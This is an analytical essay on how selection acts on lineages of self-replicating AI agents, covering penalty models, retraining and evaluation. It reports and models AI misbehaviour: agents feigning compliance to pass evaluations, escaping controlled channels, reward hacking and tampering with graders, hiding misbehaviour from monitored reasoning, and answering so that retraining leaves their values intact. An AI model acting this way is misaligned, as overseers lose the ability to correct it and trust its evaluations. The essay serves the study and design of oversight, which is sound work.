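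Scarce compute makes agents search less, though the effect in this model is modest. If trying a variant takes a twentieth as much compute as a generation of learning, trying five variants per generation uses the least compute overall. If it takes as much compute as the learning, Lo and Zhao's formula gives one variant per generation. Going from five variants to one lengthens adaptation from 4.1 generations to 6.2.

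### Borrowing between lineages

Unrelated lineages of agents could exchange code and notes, much as bacteria exchange genes. Such borrowing would weaken the link between a lineage's skills and its values.

Suppose lineage A spends 10% of its compute on a service to people and has the good notes that gave an 84% success rate in the earlier example, while lineage B has the poor notes that gave 45%. If copies are proportional to successes, A leaves 75.6 copies for every 45 of B's, so the service spreads along with the skill. Once B copies the notes, it leaves 84 copies for every 75.6 of A's, and A declines. If B had started with the better notes instead, A would have declined much more slowly by copying them.

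When lineages don't borrow from each other, a value can survive because it happens to belong to a skilled lineage, or disappear because it belongs to an unskilled one. Borrowing makes such accidents matter less, so a value's survival depends more on whether agents gain or lose compute by holding it.

### What counts as the lineage

Brennan and colleagues allow a lineage to be either the running instances of a model family or the successive versions of one agent's configuration, and one can persist while the other dies out.

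Suppose two firms share a pool of 10,000 instances. Firm P runs 6,000 instances of model X1, and firm Q runs 4,000 instances of model Y1. Each firm's agents keep their own notes, and only Q tests new notes before its agents use them. Over the next year, the developer of Y1 replaces it with Y2, and both firms switch. P also adopts Q's testing method, wins most of Q's customers and ends up with 9,000 instances.

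| Unit | Shares at the start | Shares a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | X1 60%, Y1 40% | Y2 100% |
| Model family | X 60%, Y 40% | Y 100% |
| Agents' notes | P's 60%, Q's 40% | P's 90%, Q's 10% |
| Company's method | No testing 60%, testing 40% | Testing 100% |

Neither original set of weights survived. The Y family became dominant even though the firm that first used it lost. P's notes remained in use after P gave up its model, and Q's method spread through the rival that took Q's customers. Whether instilled values persisted depends on where the firms and developers had put them. If Y2 kept the honesty that its developer trained into Y1, every instance now has it, but a limit on compute written into Q's notes has nearly disappeared.

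To find out which of these units selection acts on, a researcher could change one element at a time, for instance by giving Q's agents P's notes, and see whether the number of instances changes. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the agentic system around a model as well as the model. Such an assessment would help here, because an inspector who looked only at weights would miss what happened to the notes and the method.

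A whole company might become a unit as well. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, observes that businesses vary and compete but don't usually have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in AI software, somebody could copy the software to a new site, recruit staff and create a second firm much like the first. Franchises already do something similar with manuals. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, expects competition to favour the firms that copy themselves most reliably, and those firms to keep staff who comply with the software.

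### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

Biologists often picture evolution as a population wandering back and forth among similar designs. Harris replaces this with a tree that branches in one direction. Each point on the tree is a program. Program m designs successor n with probability Q(n, m), which depends only on m's code and the computer that runs it, so people can't set it. They do decide how much compute to give m's descendants, and that amount is m's fitness, f(m). If y(m) is the amount of m in one generation, the amount of n in the next is

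y(n) = Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

If there are 100 units of program m, with a fitness of 2 and a 30% chance of designing program n, the next generation contains 60 units of n. Harris then compares each program's share of the total. Scaling down every allotment to fit the available machines leaves these shares unchanged, so the model also covers a fixed supply of compute.

A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent. If one unit of the program has become Z units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z^(1/s) approaches as s grows. It equals the geometric mean of the average fitness in each generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first lineage, whose exponent is 1, is 3 times its original size,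 and the second, whose exponent is 2, is 512 times its original size.

A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its lineage is part of the ancestor's. If every program in the tree has such an exponent, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, even if it is common for a while.

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor, and the size of the change halves each generation. The original has a fitness of 1, and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Descendants of the better one can approach 2, but descendants of the worse one can never exceed 1. Later improvements therefore cannot make up for a bad early change, and only the line that improves at every step lasts.

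In the model, fitness doesn't necessarily rise. In 1930, the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher proved that without mutation, average fitness never falls, because it rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average. But self-designing programs don't simply copy themselves. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can fall to zero. An intelligent program might design a less fit successor by mistake, or because a worse version is a necessary step towards a better one.

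Harris's "locking" condition rules out such a decline. It requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the limit is 10 and η is 5%. Locked lines with a fitness above 9.6 grow by a factor of more than 9.6 per generation, and programs with a fitness of 9.6 or less grow more slowly. Among fitter programs that aren't locked, at least 5% of successors enter these locked lines, so the rest grow by a factor of at most 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. These locked lines therefore take over, and the same argument works for any threshold between 9.6 and 10.

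Nearly all the surviving programs have stopped redesigning themselves. This result favours exact copying, but it assumes that a program's fitness never changes once its design is locked. Locked lineages couldn't adapt if people introduced a new test or new hardware.

A weaker condition is that each program has at least a probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric mean is then at least η times the limit, but average fitness can keep going up and down.

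The upper limit on fitness matters too, because without one, each new design might be so much fitter than the last that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, even if most of its own successors are useless. Average fitness could then grow forever while most of the population had a fitness of zero. A fixed supply of compute doesn't set this limit, because only relative allotments matter and each new design could in principle outdo the last by the same factor.

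High fitness means only that people give a program's descendants a lot of compute, which they might do because the program deceives them. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a tiny share of bad programs is too large.

Harris lists several omissions from the model. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions, or adjust their designs to what people or other AIs do. They also can't merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems. Borrowing code would change the results considerably, since a lineage that took a bad early step could recover by copying from a better branch. The model also tracks average amounts, so a promising program can't disappear by accident, as a real one might if the server holding its only copy failed. The model's most useful lesson for competition among agents is that the number of copies today can be a poor guide to which lineage will last.

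### Whether culture is a better comparison

Cultural evolution, the spread of ideas and practices through learning, resembles AI development in most of the ways that biological evolution doesn't. People change ideas on purpose, combine ideas from unrelated sources and teach others what they have learned. Rainey points out that within a few generations, practices can spread between groups and transform the conditions people live in. People also choose which ideas to copy, much as firms choose which agents to run.

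How far an idea spreads depends on how many people adopt it and pass it on, which they may do even if it leaves them worse off. A chain letter spreads by threatening bad luck to anyone who fails to pass it on. Smoking became common even though it kills many smokers.

Müller and his co-authors, in a passage Boudry quotes, ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC. Boudry answers that human tastes already explain the result. He is right, but people's tastes can still lead them to spread something that harms them. The biological analogy suggests that agents may compete with people for resources, while the cultural one suggests that popular agents could leave their users worse off even if people approve every copy.

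Cultural evolution is a better guide than biological evolution to AI that people deploy, but a poor guide to agents running on stolen compute. An idea needs people to hold it, so an idea that killed all its carriers would disappear with them. An agent needs a computer, and it depends on people only while they are needed to keep that computer running. Copying a weights file is also exact, unlike retelling a story. An agent that spreads without anyone choosing it has more in common with a parasite, although it can redesign itself, which is unusual for a parasite.

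### People and AI as one individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg have suggested that people and AI could evolve into a single individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares this to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell. People might provide reproduction and energy, and AI might handle information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

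Selection can act on a person and an AI as a pair only if they reproduce together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes achieving this with a simple rule that children receive AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Combinations of person and AI that led to more children would then spread.

A bacterial experiment in Rainey's paper shows how an outside rule can create selection between groups. Each of 60 wells held a community of red and green bacteria, and the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the red bacteria persisted.

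This is good evidence that selection between groups can preserve a slower replicator. A developer could try the same with groups of agents, keeping those that retained a value such as honesty even when it slowed their replication. But the experimenters controlled which communities reproduced and could identify the trait they wanted by its colour, while honesty is much harder to measure.

The proposal doesn't fit families very well. Developers update AI software so often that the software a child inherited could change many times before that child had children. People can also switch to another company's AI whenever they like. Inheritance would be too weak for selection to have much effect, unless a law or custom kept the software fixed. Firms can copy themselves within months, so the proposal seems to fit them better.

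A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that selection already acts on a person and an AI together, so bad intentions and market pressure are part of that selection. Boudry replied that people have always used tools, and that societies have developed defences against those who misuse them. Such defences can work well against harmful combinations of person and AI even if those combinations never reproduce as a unit.

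If people and AI did merge in this way, people might not be in charge. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Hochberg thinks such a change need not be threatening, because earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life, but this offers little comfort to anyone who values that autonomy. A lineage of agents in such a union would need its human partners to keep reproducing, but it could ensure this without retaining the values its makers instilled.

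### Four decades of computer worms

Boudry argues that computer viruses and worms have already provided a natural experiment in self-replicating software. They have spread since the 1980s and can now reach billions of machines. Some change their own code to avoid detection. They still haven't taken over the internet, because an industry works to find and remove them.

One objection is that worms couldn't redesign themselves. A virus that alters its code in each copy usually changes only its appearance, not what it does. When defenders fix the flaw that a worm exploits, a person has to write a new version of the worm. By contrast, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects evolvable AI to improve itself by design.

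Computer worms reproduce, and some spread better than others, but they generate almost no useful variation of their own. Their history is good evidence of how well defenders cope with replicating software, but much weaker evidence of what evolving software would do. Guan and colleagues' agent already differs from worms in this respect, because it sometimes rewrote its code after a failed attempt.

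But software that can redesign itself is easier to catch, because it has to run a capable model. A worm can be tiny and run unnoticed on almost any computer. Another of Boudry's readers pointed out that every processor has an owner, and that an agent would struggle to hide the theft of enough compute to improve itself. Boudry agreed that it would face a constant battle with security teams. Owners are also more likely to notice missing compute when it is scarce.

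Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, a replicating agent's host is a computer, so harming people would slow the agent's spread only if it needed people to run or pay for the computers, or if the harm led people to fight back harder.

Researchers could test how much redesign matters by releasing two worms on separate sealed networks, one with fixed code and one able to rewrite itself. Defenders would fix flaws at the same rate on both networks. If the self-rewriting worm lasted much longer, the record of ordinary worms would be a poor guide to AI. If defenders removed both worms equally quickly, Boudry's argument would be much stronger.

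### Conclusions that do not need the analogy

Part of the case for concern is arithmetic and does not depend on biology. If one kind of agent ends each cycle with proportionally more compute than another, and its successors keep the trait responsible, its share of the compute grows. An inherited value that uses compute without bringing any back will therefore become less common unless somebody restores it, while one that brings in more compute than it uses will spread. Harris's point about lineages is also arithmetic, since an agent that spreads quickly but designs poor successors will eventually lose to one whose successors keep doing well.

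Predictions about what agents will be like depend much more on the comparison with living things. Müller and his co-authors predict manipulation by analogy with parasites, and Boudry predicts docility by analogy with dogs. Neither parasites nor dogs can rewrite their own design or copy a useful trait from an unrelated species within hours. Both predictions are hypotheses to test on agents, as is the idea that replicating AI and the defenders against it would reach a lasting stalemate.

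The comparison with antibiotics is only partly useful. If people shut down some agents but miss others because of an inherited trait, that trait becomes more common, whether or not bacteria are a good model for AI. Bacteria are a weaker guide to how soon such a trait appears. In bacteria, the timing depends on mutation and genes acquired from other organisms, but in AI it could also depend on what developers train into their models and what the agents can work out for themselves.

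## What retraining and oversight select for

AI developers can choose which models to copy, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed, but they can also change the models themselves. Retraining changes a model's weights, and with them the traits of its lineage. Oversight changes which lineages people copy, fund or shut down, without changing the weights. In the Price equation, retraining affects the transmission term and oversight affects the selection term. Retraining fails if some copies escape it, and oversight fails if an agent can pass its evaluations without having the value that the evaluators want.

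### Retraining against selection

Suppose lineage A keeps a value and loses 10% relative to lineage B every cycle, and developers periodically retrain enough of B's instances to bring A back to 99% of the pool. If they retrain every 10 cycles, A's share never falls below about 97%. If they wait 44 cycles, it falls to about half before each retraining.

Frequent retraining is also less work, because B spreads slowly while it is rare. In a pool of 10,000 instances, developers who retrain every 10 cycles convert an average of about 18 instances per cycle, while those who retrain every 44 cycles convert about 114.

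So a developer who can reach every copy can easily offset a 10% disadvantage. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and a developer can't retrain the copies that other people run.

Now suppose developers can't reach one of B's copies but still restore A to 99% of the other instances every 10 cycles.

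| Cycles | Copies of B out of reach, in a pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 60 | 474 |
| 80 | 2,830 |
| 90 | 5,264 |

The copies out of reach make up more than half the pool after about 89 cycles. Without retraining, B would have passed half after 44, so retraining delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. If ten copies were out of reach at the start, B would pass half after about 67 cycles.

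This assumes that nobody shuts down the copies that retraining can't reach and that those copies can take compute from the others. People can only limit the spread of such copies. Removing a tenth of them in each cycle would keep their number roughly level.

Retraining can also wear off. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded finishing a task and how often it has rewarded following a rule, then chooses between them in about those proportions. Suppose the environment has rewarded the rule 100 times and the task never, and the agent then trains in a sandbox that rewards only the task. If we ignore the agent's starting assumptions, it breaks the rule a fifth of the time after 25 rounds in the sandbox and half the time after 100.

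An agent with 1,000 earlier examples of the rule would need 1,000 rounds to reach the halfway point. If it remembered only its last 50 experiences, it would reach that point after 25 rounds, however much it had learned before. In both cases, the agent starts breaking the rule well before breaking it becomes the norm.

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes a similar result in a real model. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model to avoid deceptive behaviour, then trained it further for performance alone. Its deceptive actions increased again, and it referred less often to the safety rules it had learned. Developers who keep improving a model's skills may therefore have to keep renewing its values, even if no rival lineage exists.

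### How strong a penalty should be

Evaluators sometimes misjudge an agent. Lo and Zhao examine what follows when people penalise AIs that they judge to be self-directed by reducing the number of copies those AIs can leave. Their model has four inherited types:

- Self-directed instances put everything into their own replication and suffer the penalty when evaluators identify them.
- Compliant instances serve people, which costs them a fraction c of their growth.
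- Display instances remain self-directed but give up a fraction cD of their growth to appear aligned.
- Escape instances give up a fraction cE to replicate outside the channels that people control.

Display and escape always avoid the penalty. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant instances with probability ε, so compliant ones sometimes suffer a penalty they don't deserve. If the penalty removes a fraction π of an instance's copies, compliance beats self-direction when

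π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

and it beats both display and escape when

π < (the smaller of cD and cE, minus c) / (ε(1 − c))

If compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluations are wrong 10% of the time, compliant agents grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of normal growth.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
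|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty is a smaller burden than good conduct. A harsh penalty harms wrongly accused compliant instances so much that display, with its fixed burden of 15%, becomes the better option.

More accurate evaluation widens the range of penalties that favour compliance. At 5% error the range has no upper limit, so even a penalty of 1, which leaves no copies, favours compliance. At 20% error the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28, and above about 27% no penalty works. The range also shrinks when faking is less of a burden. If the burden of display were 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would favour compliance even at the original error rate.

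The upper limit also depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch display instances, which have learned to look compliant. If evaluators caught them one time in ten, as often as they wrongly accused compliant instances, compliance would win at every penalty above 0.12. In this model, harsh penalties backfire only when evaluators accuse compliant instances more often than they catch display instances.

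Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would keep the skills they need to judge AI for themselves. In their model, people who stay independent of AI have fewer descendants in normal times but are the only ones to reproduce after an AI failure. If independent people have 30% fewer descendants in normal times and failures occur in 5% of human generations, selection favours independence in only a sixth of people. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 0.5, a population with one-sixth independent could impose about 0.08, too little to favour compliance that carries a 10% disadvantage. Inheritance poorly describes how people acquire auditing skills, but a firm could lose its auditors much faster than selection would remove them if it dismissed them after several years without an incident.

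### When control ends

Penalties work only while people can impose them. If display was the winning type, the population was self-directed all along, and its apparent alignment disappears as soon as the penalties do, without any agent having to change its behaviour or wait for an opportunity.

Genuine compliance fades more slowly. In Lo and Zhao's example of a service that reduces growth by 5% and brings no special help in return, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles. Control may have given aligned agents a large majority, but it does not affect which type selection favours afterwards.

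With that majority, the decline can go unnoticed for some time. If aligned agents make up 99% of the pool at the start, they still make up 88% after 50 cycles, but only 37% after 100. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the average aligned share was heading for between 20% and 48%, but it was still at least 87% at the end of a human generation of 50 cycles, so an audit soon after control ended would have found little wrong.

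Selection can't bring back a type that no longer exists. If control eliminated every fully self-directed lineage, the population would settle at the least aligned type still present, unless a mutation produced a less aligned one. For AI agents this protection may be brief, since anyone with the weights could create such a variant by fine-tuning.

Rewards for good conduct can prevent the decline in aligned agents' share if they are in place when control ends. If the rewards come later, aligned agents have to recover the share they lost. At a 5% advantage per cycle, recovering from the fall to 8% would take about 53 cycles.

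### Deception that adds to real ability

In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent either serves people or only pretends to, whereas Harris considers AIs that are both useful and deceptive. In this part of the model of self-designing AIs, the compute that people allot to a program's descendants is the sum of two amounts, one due to the program's real capability and the other due to its deception of evaluators.

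Suppose capability can add up to 10 units to an AI's fitness and deception up to 3. Under the locking condition and with an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the highest achievable fitness, which is 13. An AI can reach 13 only by maximising both capability and deception. An equally capable but honest AI has a fitness of 10. If the two began with equal shares of the pool, the honest one would have less than a third of it after three generations.

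People would still get very capable AI, which may make the deception harder to notice. Performance would improve over the generations, but the evaluators' opinion of it would rise by more than the improvement justified.

The result depends on capability and deception evolving independently, so that deceiving people never makes an AI less useful. If an AI had to divide a fixed amount of effort between capability and deception, selection would favour the division that gained it the most compute. Evaluators who could sufficiently reduce the compute gained through deception would then get honest AIs. Harris also leaves out any punishment for a program that evaluators catch deceiving them.

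Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement, so that AIs cannot reproduce by charming or misleading a human judge. Harris accepts that this would not prevent reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

In an evaluation, the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, not to output code it had reproduced from memory. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A test that scored only correctness would have rewarded it for breaking the rule, and Irregular warned that training on such scores could reinforce the behavior.

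Agents can also target an automatic grader. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents received cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that the agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. It also found that some refused, showed restraint or helped without reward. These observations do not explain how the agents came to behave this way, but they make it hard to argue that removing human judges would solve the problem.

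Developers could include the rules in the score. A program can detect code copied word for word, so Irregular's rule could in principle become an objective criterion. But a fixed deduction for breaking a rule may not deter an agent when the task is valuable enough. Brennan and colleagues prove this for agents that give fixed weights to completing the task and following the rule, and choose by a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in score into a probability. If following the rule is worth 5 points, such an agent breaks it 12% of the time for a task worth 3 points, half the time for one worth 5, and more than 99% of the time for one worth 10.

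Disqualifying every run that breaks the rule avoids this trade-off, but a mistaken rule would then disqualify good work. Disqualification also works only if the grader can recognise a violation, so Harris's remedy suits conduct that software can check completely. Honesty towards a customer is much harder to check, and if the score omits it, an honest agent gets no credit for the work it turns down.

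### Simulating imperfect tests

A trait can spread because it looks good on a test, even if no AI gains anything by deceiving. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats a model as a set of beliefs, each scored on its true value to the world and on its alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test. Models whose beliefs have better alignment signals get more descendants, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

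A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. If both scores follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

When the test is uncorrelated with true value, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive, because each of the four combinations of good and bad is equally likely. The share falls to one in six at ρ = 0.5 and about one in ten at ρ = 0.8. It reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect.

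Selection can increase the share of deceptive beliefs by removing the beliefs that look bad. At ρ = 0.5, half of all beliefs have a positive signal, and a third of those are deceptive. A test that eliminated every bad-looking belief and no others would therefore double the deceptive share from one in six to one in three. In Eicher's simplest simulation, with a correlation of zero, the average deceptive share rose from the expected 25% to about 35%.

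A later version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive by the end. Part of this difference arises because Eicher also counts some beliefs from the neutral cluster as deceptive, those with a positive signal and a negative value. The simulation still shows that a good average test score can coexist with harmful beliefs. When the three clusters were about equal in size, the average true value ended near zero.

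Mutation made the tests easier to exploit. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But in mutating populations, true value fell slightly as selection strengthened, from −0.058 at the weakest setting to −0.083 at the strongest.

Eicher then tried several changes to the tests and compared each with the same baseline.

| Change | Deceptive share | True value | Test score |
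|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | Not reported as a significant change | Down 0.060 | No clear change |
| Evaluators whose tests track true value better over time | Down 4.4 points | Up 0.048, borderline | Down 0.101 |
| Both of these, with mutation | Down 8.7 points | Up 0.122 | No clear change |

Adapting the tests alone was not enough and even reduced true value. Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining the two worked best. Eicher concludes that the combination improved all three measures, although the results show no significant change in the test score.

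The simulation doesn't establish that all three ingredients are necessary, since Eicher did not test them in pairs. Better evaluators and mutation might have done as well without adaptive tests. The simulation also represents beliefs as independent numbers, and none of its models can recognise a test. The most useful result for developers is probably the formula, which shows how many deceptive beliefs a fairly good test lets through before competition begins.

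### Whether imperfect control breeds escape

Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect control of replication selects for escape. The summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that rapidly evolve resistance to pesticides.

Suppose one insect in a field of a million is resistant to a pesticide. The pesticide kills 99% of ordinary insects but only 10% of resistant ones, so each spraying multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects by 90. On average, resistant insects make up about 42% of the survivors after three sprayings and over 98% after four. If the pesticide killed only half of the ordinary insects, it would take 24 sprayings for resistant ones to become the majority.

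More effective control therefore selects more strongly for resistance, unless it is perfect. But it also leaves far fewer insects. If the insects didn't breed between sprayings, only one or two of the million would survive three sprayings with the strong pesticide. If none had been resistant at the start, the pesticide would probably have wiped them out before a resistant one appeared.

Müller and his co-authors are right about the direction of selection, but that doesn't show that imperfect control is useless. Its usefulness depends on how many agents are replicating, how often a variant that can escape appears, and how quickly people remove the rest. A developer testing a few dozen candidate models is in a much better position than a government trying to clear millions of infected machines.

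Boudry accepts the analogy for agents that already replicate in the wild, but not for the models that companies sell today. If a company finds that its model deceives people, it retrains the model and selects against deception in later releases. In a later essay, Boudry adds that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This reply works only for deception that companies notice. Retraining and selection don't act against deception that companies miss, and a model that conceals a fault during evaluation may be released more widely than one that reveals the same fault. Its spread then does depend on deceiving the evaluators. Still, nobody has yet shown deceptive lineages displacing honest ones in this way over many generations.

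A reader of Boudry's essay offers another reason for optimism. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. An AI that escaped control might likewise keep much of its trained docility, and exact copying of the weights would help preserve it. But docility would decline if it left the escaped agents with less compute, or if people found and deleted the docile ones first.

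### Models that reason about their training

Experiments on current models provide some evidence that penalties can teach concealment. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reports training two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

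The training also made the models say more explicitly that they suspected a test. The Decoder reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed this suspicion from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only when a model thinks it is being tested. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage. Safety training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

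In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, explain that a model's behaviour is harder to interpret when the model reasons about how it will be graded. This reasoning doesn't always improve its score. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. The result may then depend on whether the model guessed correctly what the grader rewards.

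According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on LessWrong, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their current behaviour because of how it will affect their successors through training. In some cases, they describe those successors as future versions of themselves.

Such reasoning could make retraining less reliable. A model that believes its training rewards one answer, but thinks another is right, might give the rewarded answer so that training leaves its values alone. Training that rewards an answer is unlikely to change a model that already gives it, whatever the model's motive, so the model could keep those values through many rounds of retraining. This would preserve good values as well as bad ones, and the developer would see the same answers either way. If this behavior became common and passed from one version to the next, it would be retraining's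 closest analogue to pesticide resistance.

### Telling the value from its appearance

Researchers could test an oversight system on agents whose behavior they already know. They could make three versions of one model: one that always follows a rule, one that follows it only when there are signs of a test, and one that ignores it. In each cycle, evaluators who didn't know which version was which would decide how many copies of each to run.

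If the consistently honest version gained on the one that behaves well only in tests, the oversight would be selecting for honesty, whereas an unchanged ratio would mean it was selecting only for good behaviour in tests. The test-aware version might even gain, because breaking the rule outside tests lets it finish more work, and oversight would then be favouring the wrong agents. In terms of the Price equation, the researchers would measure the covariance between an agent's number of copies and its actual conduct, instead of its test scores.

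Repeating the trial with different penalties would test Lo and Zhao's prediction. If harsher penalties helped the test-aware version, the researchers could check whether evaluators were accusing honest agents more often than they caught dishonest ones. They could also check whether replacing the test questions each cycle helped. Eicher's results suggest it might when the evaluators are also improving.

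Removing the penalties would give another clue about whether the agents' good conduct was sincere. If following the rule reduces growth by 5%, selection can shift the ratio of honest to dishonest agents by only about 5% in the first cycle. If good conduct fell from 99% to 60% in that cycle, most of the drop must have come from agents that had behaved well only to avoid the penalties. The agents would have to believe that the penalties had really ended, because an agent that suspected a trick might keep behaving well.

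The rare failures that Müller and colleagues worry about are harder to rule out. If an agent breaks a rule in one in 10,000 situations, a test of 1,000 situations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Evaluators would need about 30,000 clean results to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Even then, the result would apply to the agent's ordinary work only if it behaved the same way there as in tests. Evaluators could check this by comparing its test results with records of its ordinary work, including work it had no reason to think anyone would inspect.
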